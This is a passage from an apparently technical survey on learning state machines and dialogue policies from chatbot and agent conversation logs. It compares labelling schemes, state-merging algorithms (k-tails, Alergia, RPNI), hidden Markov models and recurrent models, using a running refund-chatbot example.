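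The Dialog2Flow data show how a set of labels can be too coarse or too fine. If you keep only the 18 dialogue acts, *inform* covers 65% of all utterances, and a table of acts would show mostly one party informing the other. Adding the slots gives 3,982 labels, but more than half of them have 100 examples or fewer among 3.4 million utterances.

Replay fitness, the share of steps in logged conversations that the machine permits, does not help in choosing how detailed the labels should be, because a machine with a single label permits everything. Cho and colleagues found a fitness of at least 0.999 at every level of detail they tried. For an airline service agent, labels based on the speaker's role gave a machine with 6 states, and labels based on the tool gave one with 18. Both replay the logs almost perfectly, but only the larger one shows which tools the agent used.

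The question the shop wants answered is a better guide. If it wants to know how the chatbot treats late returns, the labels have to separate late orders from others but can ignore the type of shoe. A two-level scheme allows the level of detail to be changed later. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 947,383 agent steps with 46 detailed actions in 10 groups. They then calculated transitions between the groups, which gives 100 possible transitions instead of 2,116. The detailed labels remain available for examining any one group.

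### Checking the labels

When two people label the same turns, the share on which they agree can mislead. If both use STATEMENT for 90% of turns and OTHER for the rest, they would agree 82% of the time by picking at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people.

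Arumugam and colleagues' annotators agreed on 71% of utterances, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. Agreement varied widely by label, with a pairwise kappa of 0.86 for "negative answer" and 0.20 for "defending/explanation". A transition into "defending/explanation" is therefore much less trustworthy than one into "negative answer", even if both are based on hundreds of examples.

Language models can come close to human agreement when the label set is clear. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), two people labelled 105 turns with a newly designed set of acts and agreed with a kappa of 0.84. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.82 with one of them and 0.77 with the other. But on the 56 clinical acts, the best model Arumugam and colleagues tested had an F1 score of only 0.21 when every label counted equally, although models recognised broad families such as questions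 and statements much better. Agreement therefore still needs to be checked on each new label set.

The check should also include hard cases. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) examined ratings of chatbot replies. All five human raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and a language model matched the human verdict best where the raters agreed. The same problem probably applies to labeling dialogue acts, so a sample of easy turns would make the model look more reliable than it is.

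#### Repeated runs

A language model may label the same log differently the second time. With a fixed list of labels, one can run the model twice and calculate kappa between the runs. If the model also invents the categories, as in ATLAS, their names will change between runs, so it makes more sense to check whether pairs of turns share a label in each run.

The merging stage deserves the most attention because one decision there affects the whole log. In the earlier example, the refund chatbot refused 20% of checked orders and offered store credit on 15%. If one run merges these two actions into DENY-CASH and the next keeps them separate, the same conversations produce a denial rate of 35% in the first run and a refusal rate of 20% in the second. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call their set of labels stable, but they report neither a repeated run nor a human check of the labels.

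#### Intentions and hindsight

Some labels go beyond what the text shows. A reader can verify "mentions a lawyer" in the log, but "tries to intimidate the chatbot" is a guess about the customer's purpose. Annotators had the same trouble with "defending/explanation", which requires them to decide whether a patient is justifying an answer or simply adding to it. In *Mind the Goal* (2025), a study of chatbot evaluation, human reviewers disagreed with model-made labels about the cause of a failure in 17% of dialogues, compared with 13% for labels about the user's goals or the quality of a turn, a small difference in the expected direction.

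Zhao and colleagues guard against invented evidence by requiring the labelling model to quote the agent's exact words for each label. This guarantees that the words exist, but the label may still not fit them. From these labels they derive a trait called "planful", on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 score highest. A quotation such as "first I'll check the order" shows that the agent wrote a plan, but not whether the plan influenced its next move.

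Hindsight can also influence the labels. In its third stage, ATLAS gives the language model the whole run, including how it ended. The model could therefore label an early observation "exploitable" because the agent exploited it later. The chain would then show that exploitable findings lead to success, partly because the labels were chosen with knowledge of the outcome. Arumugam and colleagues' annotators also saw the following turn, which is reasonable for studying a conversation but risky for predicting its next step. Zhao and colleagues give their labeller only the step itself, the current observation and the eight steps before it. This is safer for inspecting a policy, since the chatbot didn't know the future when it chose its move.

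## Merging labelled conversations into a state machine

Once every turn has a label, each logged conversation is a short sequence of symbols. The simplest machine that fits these sequences is a prefix tree, which has one node for every distinct beginning and permits only the logged conversations. State merging can then shrink the tree by joining nodes that a merging rule treats as equivalent. The resulting machine usually also permits conversations that are not in the log, and the merging rule determines which ones.

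### Three refund logs

Suppose the shop has only three conversations, labelled by the chatbot's moves:

1. ask-id, check, approve, bye
2. ask-id, check, refuse, ask-id, check, escalate, bye
3. ask-id, check, refuse, bye

All three start with ask-id and check, so they share those nodes and then split:

```
start -- ask-id -- check --+-- approve -- bye
                           |
                           +-- refuse --+-- bye

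|

+-- ask-id -- check -- escalate -- bye
```

The tree has 11 nodes, counting the start. It records the logged conversations exactly, but it has no path for a new conversation that takes one different step. Paths seldom repeat in real logs. Cho and colleagues counted 1,730 different paths in 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent.

Their merging rule is to join all nodes that have the same last label. In the refund tree, the two ask-id nodes become one state, as do the two check nodes and the three bye nodes, which leaves seven states. The counts on the branches add up:

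| State | Times the chatbot left it | Where it went next |
|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | ask-id 1 |
| ask-id | 4 | check 1 |
| check | 4 | approve 1/4, refuse 1/2, escalate 1/4 |
| approve | 1 | bye 1 |
| refuse | 2 | ask-id 1/2, bye 1/2 |
| escalate | 1 | bye 1 |
| bye | 0 | (end) |

The machine now permits "ask-id, check, escalate, bye" and gives it a probability of 1/4, although no log contains it. In the logs, the chatbot escalated only after refusing once and checking again.

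You can't see the mistake in the overall totals. Over many runs, a third of the machine's conversations end in approval, a third in escalation and a third in refusal, exactly as in the logs. But three quarters of its escalations come straight after the first check, so a manager who reads the diagram would conclude that the chatbot often hands customers over without giving them an answer.

The same rule also adds conversations that make sense. For example, the machine allows an approval after a second check, which could happen if the customer had mistyped the order number the first time. It can also repeat the loop of refusing and checking any number of times.

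Cho and colleagues add a cleaning step that deletes any transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state. With three logs, this would remove both approval and escalation after a check, so the step suits only larger collections. Even there, it can delete the rare lapses that an inspector is looking for.

### Looking ahead with k-tails

Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman's 1972 k-tails algorithm merges two nodes if the same sequences of up to $k$ labels follow both, regardless of what came before them.

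With $k = 2$, the two check nodes in the refund tree stay separate because "approve, bye" can follow the first and "escalate, bye" the second. The approve and escalate nodes merge because only "bye" follows either one. The resulting state machine has eight states and permits exactly the three logged conversations.

With $k = 1$, the two ask-id nodes match because "check" follows both. Merging them creates a state from which "check" leads to two different nodes. A deterministic machine can't allow that, so the two check nodes have to merge as well. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call this an implied merge. The resulting machine again allows escalation after a first check. A user of k-tails therefore has to choose between a machine that allows conversations not found in the log and one that allows only the logged conversations. That choice depends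 on $k$, which the log doesn't determine.

### What positive examples cannot settle

More logs wouldn't necessarily identify the right machine. In 1967, E. Mark Gold considered a learner that sees examples from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. The learner succeeds if its guess is eventually correct and never changes again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every finite-state language from positive examples alone, meaning examples that belong to the language. Here, the language is the set of label sequences the chatbot can produce.

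A version of the argument fits the refund chatbot. Suppose that it either stops refusing after some fixed number of refusals in a conversation, or has no limit at all. A learner that can identify every possible limit can also be made to fail:

1. Show it conversations with at most one refusal until it guesses that the limit is one. It must guess this eventually, because the limit might really be one.
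2. Add conversations with two refusals until it guesses two, then conversations with three, and so on.
3. Taken together, these examples come from a chatbot with no limit, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever.

A learner can avoid this by guessing "no limit" early, but if the true limit is three, that guess is wrong and no logged conversation will contradict it.

Cho and colleagues cite Gold's theorem and claim to recover only which label directly follows which, not the process that generated the runs. They also argue that agents' small label sets make the problem tractable. A small label set keeps the machine small, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, which arises in the refusal example with only a handful of labels.

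Gold's theorem treats a conversation as either possible or impossible. Logs also show how often each event happens, so the absence of an event can count as evidence. If the chatbot escalated after a quarter of first checks, the chance of seeing no escalations would be 42% in three logs but only about 1 in 5,600 in thirty.

### Alergia: merging by frequency

Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, turns this idea into a merging rule. For two nodes visited $n_1$ and $n_2$ times, it takes the number of times, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that a given label came next. The nodes count as compatible on that label if

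$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right).$$

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed share is likely to be from the true one. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the test more likely to allow a merge. Alergia repeats the test for every label and for the share of conversations that end at each node, then does the same for the nodes that follow.

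Cho and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.005$, which makes the square root in the limit about 1.73. In the refund tree, the chatbot reached the first check node three times and never escalated, and reached the second once and escalated. The escalation rates therefore differ by 1, the largest possible difference. The limit is $1.73 \times (0.58 + 1) = 2.73$, so Alergia merges the nodes. With a thousand copies of each log, the limit falls to 0.09, and Alergia keeps the nodes separate.

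The test can miss smaller differences. Suppose the chatbot approves 55% of ordinary customers and 60% of those who have threatened a bad review. With 1,000 visits to each node, the limit is 0.11, so Alergia treats the two groups as one. With 10,000 visits, the limit falls to 0.035 and the groups get separate states. Machines built with Alergia therefore tend to gain states as the log grows.

### Using inputs as evidence

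Logs that record what the chatbot was responding to can rule out a merge without any negative examples. Suppose that the database returned "late order" for both checks in log 2, but the chatbot refused after one and escalated after the other. A deterministic machine can't give two different outputs for the same input in the same state, so the two checks must belong to different states.

Von Berg and Aichernig, whose open-source library AALpy is for learning state machines, describe how a state-merging algorithm processes a prefix tree. The algorithm keeps a set of confirmed states, initially just the start state. It compares each node one step beyond this set with every confirmed state. If a node is incompatible with all of them, it becomes a new confirmed state. Otherwise, the algorithm merges a compatible pair and carries out any further merges this requires. It repeats the process until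 every remaining node is a confirmed state.

The classic algorithm for this is RPNI, which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. RPNI accepts any merge that causes no contradiction. A later algorithm, EDSM, prefers the merge with the most evidence, measured by how many pairs of nodes it had to check for compatibility.

Both algorithms use contradictions in the log to rule out merges. If the log has no separate inputs and no conversations marked as impossible, there are no contradictions, and all the states can merge into one that permits any sequence. A neural chatbot that picks its words partly at random can cause too many contradictions, because the same state can produce different outputs. For such systems, AALpy includes a version of Alergia that handles inputs and outputs.

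### Twelve collections of agent runs

With the last-label rule, Cho and colleagues built a machine with only 7 to 43 states for each of their twelve collections of agent runs. The table compares five of these machines with the ones other algorithms built from the same training runs. The airline and telecom agents, which talk to simulated customers, are the most like the refund chatbot.

| Runs | Last-label rule | Alergia | k-tails, k = 1 | k-tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
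|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 18 | 23 | 38 | 732 | 6,506 |
| Telecom service | 43 | 75 | 211 | timed out | 63,897 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 35 | 75 | 333 | 59,510 |
| WebArena (websites) | 25 | 149 | 25 | 164 | 382 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 8 | 8 | 35 | 96 | 476 |

Cho and colleagues prove that the last-label rule always gives one state per label plus a start state. They attribute the small machines to regular behaviour, but an agent that chose among 24 labels at random would also get 25 states. The identical state counts across five random splits of the data are unsurprising for the same reason.

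The number of transitions is better evidence of regularity. With 25 states and 24 labels, SWE-agent's machine could have 600 transitions, but it has only 51. Cho and colleagues also shuffled the steps of real runs, and no machine they tested accepted more than 0.1% of the shuffled runs.

The machines detected missing steps less reliably. When the researchers deleted one step from a run, the telecom machine still accepted the result 39% of the time, and the airline machine 23%. The invented refund conversation has the same kind of fault, since it is log 2 with three steps missing.

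#### RPNI and Alergia as rivals

Cho and colleagues report machines 15 to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's, but the comparison is unfair. They gave RPNI no negative examples, and their version of it merged almost nothing as a result. They also stopped it after two minutes on most collections, so its state counts are close to the size of the raw prefix tree. EDSM, also run without negative examples, collapsed to one state on every collection where they report its result.

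Alergia is the more serious rival. Its machines had one to six times as many states and replayed new runs about equally well. Cho and colleagues count the extra states against it, because Alergia separates situations that permit the same moves but with different probabilities. However, someone inspecting a policy may want that separation. For example, if threats raise the chance of a refund from 55% to 60%, the same moves are possible whether or not a customer makes a threat, and only their frequencies differ.

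#### How much data is enough

The last-label rule is fast, taking between 1 and 110 milliseconds in the cases that Cho and colleagues timed. It also comes with a guarantee. If the machine for all possible runs has $r$ transitions, and each appears in a run with probability at least $p$, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs are enough to observe all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. The refund machine has nine transitions. If the rarest appears in one conversation in a thousand, the shop needs about 5,200 logs to be 95% sure of seeing every transition at least once. It would need more if it also deleted transitions that occur only once. This guarantee covers only which labels can follow which, so even a complete set of transitions could still include the false escalation.

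#### Predicting the next step

Cho and colleagues also tested how well the machines predict the next label. If $p_i$ is the probability that the machine gave to the label that actually came next at step $i$, the cross-entropy over $n$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p_1}+\log_2\frac{1}{p_2}+\dots+\log_2\frac{1}{p_n}\right).$$

A lower value means better predictions. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely options. The table gives averages over five collections, using runs held back from training.

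| Basis for the prediction | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| RPNI's states | 3.40 |
| Overall label frequencies | 2.44 |
| Last-label machine | 0.93 |
| Regression on the last seven labels | 0.75 |
| The same regression plus the machine's state | 0.73 |

The machine reduces the uncertainty from about 5.4 equally likely options to about 1.9. RPNI does worse than plain frequencies because it spreads the data over so many states that most have hardly any observations.

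The improvement comes from knowing the previous label. Cho and colleagues found that, on all twelve collections, the machine's predictions match to within 0.0009 bits those of a bigram model, which counts how often each label follows another. This is almost inevitable, because the state is the last label. Cho and colleagues also write that runs containing the same labels in a different order reach different states, but that is true only if the runs end in different labels. In the refund machine, a customer whose order the chatbot is checking for the first time is in the same state as a customer it has already refused.

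On SWE-agent, the regression on seven labels reduced the cross-entropy by more than a third, from 1.07 to 0.69 bits. The first-order assumption therefore discards a good deal of usable information from earlier steps, at least for this agent. Cho and colleagues' table of prediction results omits Alergia, so it doesn't show whether Alergia's extra states would recover any of that information.

A last-label machine is still a useful first look at a log. It is quick to build, every state has a readable name, and every transition can be traced to real conversations. But it is reliable only for single steps. For the refund chatbot, it correctly shows that a quarter of checks led to escalation, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that a customer can expect escalation after one check.

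### Exact paths for call-centre designers

Sastre Martínez and Nugent (2022) had already encountered these invented paths in their work for *Inferring Ranked Dialog Flows from Human-to-Human Conversations*, which aimed to show chatbot designers what call-centre staff usually do. They had tried a graph that joins turns with the same label. From the dialogues A-B-C and D-B-E, it produced the paths A-B-E and D-B-C, which nobody had followed. It also created loops, which prevented them from loading the flows into chatbot platforms.

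Their alternative starts with human conversations in which software has labelled the agents' questions and answers. It leaves out greetings and similar remarks, and uses the customers' words only as examples in the diagram. Each conversation begins as a separate chain of states. The algorithm then finds the smallest deterministic machine that permits exactly the same sequences. In effect, this is k-tails with no limit on $k$, since two nodes merge only if everything that can follow them is identical. On the three refund logs, it gives the same eight-state machine as $k = 2$.

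Sastre Martínez and Nugent tried the method on 492 restaurant-booking dialogues from MultiWOZ, a public dataset of conversations between people. Merging reduced the machine from 4,083 states to 1,704 in about four seconds on a laptop. It still contained 488 separate paths, so hardly any two dialogues followed the same one. A diagram of that size is too large to read, so the software ranks the paths and shows a few at a time.

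In the trial, paths were ranked by the sum of the counts along them, which favours long conversations. In the refund example, each log occurs once, but log 2 scores 13 while the others score 9. A designer might easily mistake the top path for the most common conversation. The paper includes sample diagrams but no comparison with another method and no test of whether designers find the flows useful.

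### The widest path through a graph

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2024), in *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations*, returned to joining turns by label but kept only the most frequent paths. They used a language model to summarise each turn as a short phrase, or canonical form, such as "request order progress". They then grouped similar phrases, made each group a node, and weighted each arrow by how often one phrase followed another.

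To find the main flow, they treat the graph as a network of pipes, with the weights as capacities. The width of a path $P$ is that of its narrowest pipe,

$$F(P) = \min_{e \in P} w(e),$$

where $w(e)$ is the weight of arrow $e$. The algorithm looks for the widest path from the most common opening phrase to the most common closing one. It can then add digressions, which are wide routes that branch off the main path and differ enough from it in meaning.

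Width doesn't measure how many conversations took the whole path. If a hundred conversations follow A-B-C and another hundred follow D-B-E, the path A-B-E has a width of 100, although no conversation followed it.

Sreedhar and colleagues tested the method on two public collections. In one, SGD, crowdworkers had reworded dialogues that a program had outlined. In the other, ABCD, people had acted out customer-service cases from a script. The researchers compared the widest path with flows that GPT-4-turbo wrote from the same labelled conversations:

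| Measure | Widest path | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Wording overlap (BLEU), SGD | 27.9 | 26.3 |
| Wording overlap (BLEU), ABCD | 30.1 | 28.5 |
| Turns matched in order, SGD (average of 19.1 turns) | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Turns matched in order, ABCD (average of 11.4 turns) | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The widest path was consistently but only slightly ahead. It also beat the longest path and the path with the largest total weight in the same graph by 8 to 12 BLEU points. Adding one digression raised its BLEU scores by less than a point. Even the better method produced a flow that matched only a third to two fifths of the turns in a typical conversation.

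Human annotators also checked 50 SGD conversations from five types of task. They found a use for 73% of the steps in the widest paths and 69% of those in GPT-4-turbo's flows, but GPT-4-turbo scored higher on three of the five tasks. Sreedhar and colleagues chose two tasks that favoured widest paths, two that favoured GPT-4-turbo and one where the methods were close, so the average doesn't indicate which is better overall. Labelling errors also affect these results, because the labelling model correctly identified the purpose of 87% of agent turns but only 70% of user turns.

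### Workflows written by a language model

Choubey and colleagues ask a language model to write the procedure instead of building a graph. They found that a simple prompt tends to lose the conditions. For example, the model may write "check for a system error, then ask for the membership level" when the agent should ask only if there was no error.

In their method, the model first writes a dialogue between two imaginary colleagues. A "guide" asks about each decision, such as what to do when there is no system error, and an "implementer" answers from the logged conversations. The model then writes the workflow using both the logs and this dialogue. GPT-4o received 75 conversations for each type of request.

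They split each correct workflow into all its possible cases and counted how many a service bot resolved correctly when it followed the extracted workflow. They tested eight language models from 2024 and early 2025, including the four below, on ABCD and on a cleaner synthetic version of it. The table shows the average percentage of cases resolved for each type of request.

| Model | ABCD, simple prompt | ABCD, questions and answers | Synthetic, simple prompt | Synthetic, questions and answers |
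|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 58.6 | 68.9 | 86.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.2 | 52.4 | 91.4 | 89.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 88.4 |
| o3-mini | 57.1 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 89.5 |

With the correct workflows, the bot resolved 96.9%, so the simulation accounts for little of the shortfall. The questions and answers helped in all but one of these comparisons. Results were much better on synthetic conversations, where agents never skip or reorder steps, which suggests that noise in the ABCD logs causes many of the errors.

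In delivery cases, the models often wrote that the agent should look up the shipping status, when the correct procedure was to ask the customer. This error appeared with both sets of conversations, and Choubey and colleagues attribute it to the models' built-in knowledge. The models also dropped alternatives, reducing "full name or account ID" to one of the two.

This kind of invention is harder to detect than the false escalation in the refund machine. The shop can trace each arrow in that machine back to the conversations that produced it, and see that the only escalation came after a refusal. A sentence in a written workflow has no counts attached. It may describe what the agents did, or the language model may have filled in what a sensible company would typically do.

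### Strategy trees for negotiation

In the cases so far, both sides want roughly the same thing. *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts strategies from conversations where the two sides want different things, such as haggling over a price or persuading someone to donate to charity. A useful strategy in these settings depends on the order of several moves, for example building trust before asking for money.

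METRO starts from transcripts of human experts, with a strategy label for each expert turn and a record of whether the conversation succeeded. It then builds a set of trees in four steps:

1. It cuts each transcript after every turn, which gives many pairs of a past and a future.
2. It converts the text of each past into an embedding and groups similar pasts with k-means. Each group serves as one dialogue state.
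3. For each state, it arranges the sequences of moves that followed into a tree and joins identical sequences.
4. It scores each branch by how often it led to success and keeps only the best ones.

The scores also include a confidence term for each move, based on the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of a success rate. This gives a branch with a few lucky successes less credit than one with a long record. At the usual 95% level, three successes out of three give a lower bound of 0.44, while 80 out of 100 give 0.71.

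During a new conversation, METRO finds the state closest to the dialogue so far. A language model then turns that state's tree into advice about the next move and the longer plan.

Yang and colleagues compared METRO with seven other methods, with language models simulating the other party. METRO persuaded 78.0% of the simulated donors, compared with 77.0% for the best rival. In haggling, it reached a deal in 57.5% of cases, compared with 49.5% for the best rival, although another method obtained better prices. With human participants, METRO's lead in success rate was about three percentage points for donations and less than two for haggling. Its clearest improvement is therefore in haggling with simulated sellers.

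METRO's trees match the behavior in the logs less closely than any of the other flows do, because the algorithm removes branches that tended to fail and adds moves that a language model proposed after reading the transcripts.

METRO defines a state using the whole conversation so far, not just the last label. A customer who has been threatening a bad review for six turns could therefore end up in a different state from one who has just arrived, even if the chatbot's last move was the same. But METRO's states are harder to understand than one like "Check", which would be clear to anyone at the shop. Each METRO state is a cluster of similar texts, and someone has to read a sample of them to work out what they have in common.

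## Learning hidden dialogue states from text

State-merging algorithms treat their labels as correct, so a labelling mistake carries over into the finite-state machine they learn. A hidden Markov model can learn the states and the transition table together from the words, using a turn's place in the conversation to help decide its state. In the refund logs, "ok, thanks" usually ends the conversation when it follows "I've refunded your order", but it means the customer is waiting when it follows "I'm checking your order".

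### Hidden Markov models of conversation

Ananlada Chotimongkol applied hidden Markov models to task-based conversations in a 2008 doctoral thesis. *Acquiring Domain-Specific Dialog Information from Task-Oriented Human-Human Interaction through an Unsupervised Learning* (Chotimongkol and Rudnicky, 2008) describes the wider aim of using conversations between people to acquire the knowledge needed to configure a dialogue system.

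Zhai and Williams (2014), in *Discovering Latent Structure in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, summarise the thesis's model. Each utterance belongs to one hidden state, and each state has its own probability for every word in the vocabulary. The model draws the words of an utterance independently from its state's list, then picks the next state from the transition table. If $x_t$ is the text of turn $t$ and $z_t$ its state, a conversation of $T$ turns has probability

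$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\prod_{w\in x_t}p(w\mid z_t).$$

A "refusal" state in the refund logs would give high probabilities to words like "sorry" and "window". The model ignores word order, so it treats "I can refund you, not exchange it" and "I can exchange it, not refund you" as the same utterance.

#### Fitting the model

At the start, nobody knows which state any turn belongs to, so there is nothing to count. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from random guesses and alternates between two steps:

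1. Using the current probabilities, it calculates how likely each state is for each turn. The forward-backward algorithm does this efficiently, taking account of both earlier and later turns.
2. It recounts the words and transitions, dividing each turn among the states in proportion to those likelihoods.

Suppose "ok, thanks" is equally likely in a "waiting" state and a "closing" state, and the previous turn was definitely an approval. If approvals lead to closing 90% of the time and to waiting 10%, the "ok, thanks" turn is 90% likely to be closing. If the next turn is "goodbye", which is five times as likely after closing as after waiting, that probability rises to $4.5/4.6$, or 98%. In the recount, the "ok, thanks" turn adds 0.98 to the closing state's count for "thanks" and 0.02 to the waiting state's.

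EM never lowers the probability of the logs from one round to the next, so it converges. However, it may converge to a local optimum, and another random start may lead to different states.

#### Acts and topics on Twitter

Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2010), in *Unsupervised Modeling of Twitter Conversations*, fitted such a model to 10,000 Twitter conversations of three to six posts. They hoped to discover dialogue acts, but EM partly sorted the posts by subject. One state consisted of posts about food, including pasta bake, tacos and a roast-beef restaurant. EM favours states that help predict the next post, and people discussing food tend to keep discussing it. Refund logs could likewise produce a "shoes" state and a "headphones" state, each followed mostly by itself, and the table would not show who gets a refund.

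To avoid this, Ritter and colleagues let each word come from one of three sources: the post's state, the conversation's topic, or general English. The shared topic makes the forward-backward calculation impossible, so they used Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each hidden variable at random given the current values of all the others. When they gave the model ten states, they could interpret eight, and the model rarely used the other two. Three of the states typically open a conversation: a status update, a shared link, and a question to followers.

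Ritter and colleagues also tested how well each model could put the posts of an unseen conversation back in order. The plain model, when fitted by Gibbs sampling, did better than the one with topics, probably because neighbouring posts share subject words. But they found the model with topics by far the easiest to interpret, so choosing between the two on predictive accuracy alone would have meant picking the less interpretable one.

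#### A bus service with a known flowchart

Zhai and Williams instead model each state as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of word probabilities, and all states share the same set of topics. For example, a state in which the system asks for a bus route could combine a topic for asking with a topic for routes.

One of the collections is unusually well suited to inspecting a learned policy because the system behind it ran on a deterministic program with a known flowchart. It contains about 850 calls to an automated bus-timetable service in Pittsburgh. Speech recognition got 30–40% of the callers' words wrong, but with ten states and ten topics, the most probable path through the learned diagram still agreed with the flowchart. The system asks for the route and the locations, checks whether the caller is travelling now, and reads out the times.

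Zhai and Williams judged the agreement by eye. They considered several ways to measure it but found them all difficult to justify. The learned arrows have probabilities, although the program made no random choices. Each state covers a system prompt and the caller's answer, so the probabilities reflect what callers said and how well the recogniser understood them, as in any table that mixes user behaviour with the policy.

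The other collection holds about 2,000 technical-support chats between people. The plain model, with 20 states, assigned the same state to clients' acknowledgements near the start of a chat and their thanks at the end, because both consist largely of words like "ok", "thank" and "help". Combining them creates false paths, much as merging by last label does. A reader could follow the arrows from the greeting through "ok, thank you" to the goodbye and conclude that many clients leave without getting help. One of the versions with topics assigned the two situations different states.

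#### How many states?

The usual test is to fit the model with different numbers of states and compare the probabilities it gives to unseen conversations. Ritter and colleagues tried between 5 and 40 states. With EM, adding states tended to make the unseen conversations less probable, because the extra states fitted chance patterns in the training data. Gibbs sampling, combined with a prior that favours states with only a few common words and a few common successors, gave the unseen conversations much higher probabilities.

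Zhai and Williams tried 10, 20 and 30 states and found that different tests favoured different models. On the support chats, two versions that let words come from outside the state gave unseen text the highest probability, but the simplest version with topics was best at restoring the order of turns. They suggest that the extra sources of words may leave less information in the states. This would matter to someone who wants to interpret the states, and measuring the probability of unseen text wouldn't reveal it.

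### Recurrent models with discrete states

Shi and colleagues wanted each state to reflect more of the conversation than the previous state captures. They used a variational recurrent neural network, which passes a continuous vector, $h_t$, from one exchange to the next to summarize the conversation so far. At each exchange, the network also picks one of $N$ discrete states, $z_t$, and must reconstruct the user's utterance and the reply from $z_t$ and $h_{t-1}$.

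They built two main versions, which differ in how the network predicts the next state before it has read the exchange:

$$\text{D-VRNN: } z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(\varphi(h_{t-1})), \qquad \text{DD-VRNN: } z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(\varphi(z_{t-1})).$$

Here $\varphi$ is a small network that gives each state a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. D-VRNN predicts the state from the entire dialogue so far. It therefore contains no transition table, and Shi and colleagues make one afterwards by counting how often state $j$ follows state $i$. DD-VRNN predicts the state from the previous state alone. There are only $N$ possible previous states, so the $N$ sets of probabilities form the transition table, which training adjusts directly.

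Suppose the refund chatbot escalates 10% of customers after one refusal and 80% after two, and both groups are in a single "refused" state. D-VRNN can still predict both rates correctly, because its running summary can hold the number of refusals. But if the groups are equally large, the table counted afterwards shows 45%, which is wrong for both. In DD-VRNN, the prediction itself has to be 45% for both groups unless the network uses two states, so training favors splitting them.

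Both versions learn by maximising the sum over all exchanges of

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x_t\mid z_{\le t},x_{<t})\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid x_{\le t},z_{<t})\,\|\,p(z_t\mid x_{<t},z_{<t})\big),$$

where $q$ is the network's estimate of the state after reading the exchange and $p$ is its prediction beforehand. The left-hand term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, penalises states that the network couldn't have predicted. The states therefore have to describe the present exchange and also follow one another in a regular way.

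The network can also reconstruct much of an exchange from the running summary $h_{t-1}$ without using the discrete state. Shi and colleagues added terms to the objective to discourage this, but the summary remains an input in both versions. So even in DD-VRNN, two exchanges in the same state can lead to different replies because of information in $h_{t-1}$ that the table doesn't show.

#### Comparison with k-means and hidden Markov models

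Shi and colleagues compared D-VRNN's groups with those of k-means to test whether the states reflect context. For each group, they measured word overlap among the exchanges and, separately, among the turns preceding them, using cosine similarity (1 means identical word proportions).

| Method | Similarity of the exchanges | Similarity of the preceding turns |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.536 | 0.320 |
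| D-VRNN | 0.357 | 0.351 |

In one example, a user says "weather this morning" and the system confirms the time. D-VRNN puts this exchange in one state when the user is answering the system's question about the date, and in another when the user has already received one report and wants a second. K-means puts both in the same group. The real evidence of sensitivity to context is the small rise from 0.320 to 0.351. The larger drop in the other column isn't evidence of it, since a random grouping would also lower that value.

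Shi and colleagues also compared the probability each model gave to unseen conversations. All their models far outperformed Zhai and Williams's simplest topic model on both datasets, and their results varied less with the number of states. DD-VRNN did best on the restaurant conversations, particularly with only five or seven states. D-VRNN was the most consistent across datasets, so they used it for later experiments. A third version, which gave extra weight to names and other specific details, did worse on the restaurant data.

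This result doesn't show that the discrete states are better, because a neural model might outperform the hidden Markov model even if its states were meaningless. The neural models generate words in order using the running summary, while the hidden Markov model draws each word independently, based only on the state.

The diagrams are more direct evidence. D-VRNN separated exchanges in which the system found a restaurant from those in which it found none, which affects how the dialogue continues. It didn't separate requests by food, area and price, because users tended to mention several of these at once. The hidden Markov model merged some states even when it had ten available.

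#### Using the table as a reward

Shi and colleagues then used D-VRNN's restaurant table to train a new chatbot by trial and error with a simulated user. The chatbot normally earned 20 points for completing the task, lost 10 for failing, and lost 1 for each extra turn. In the new scheme, it also lost points when its choice of action differed from the table's:

$$R=-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{table}}\,\|\,p_{\text{chatbot}})=-\sum_a p_{\text{table}}(a)\ln\frac{p_{\text{table}}(a)}{p_{\text{chatbot}}(a)}.$$

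If the table gives "present results" a probability of 0.8 and "ask again" 0.2, a chatbot with the same probabilities loses no points, while one with the probabilities reversed loses 0.83. The text describes this reward as applying at every turn, but the algorithm in the appendix applies it only to repeated questions.

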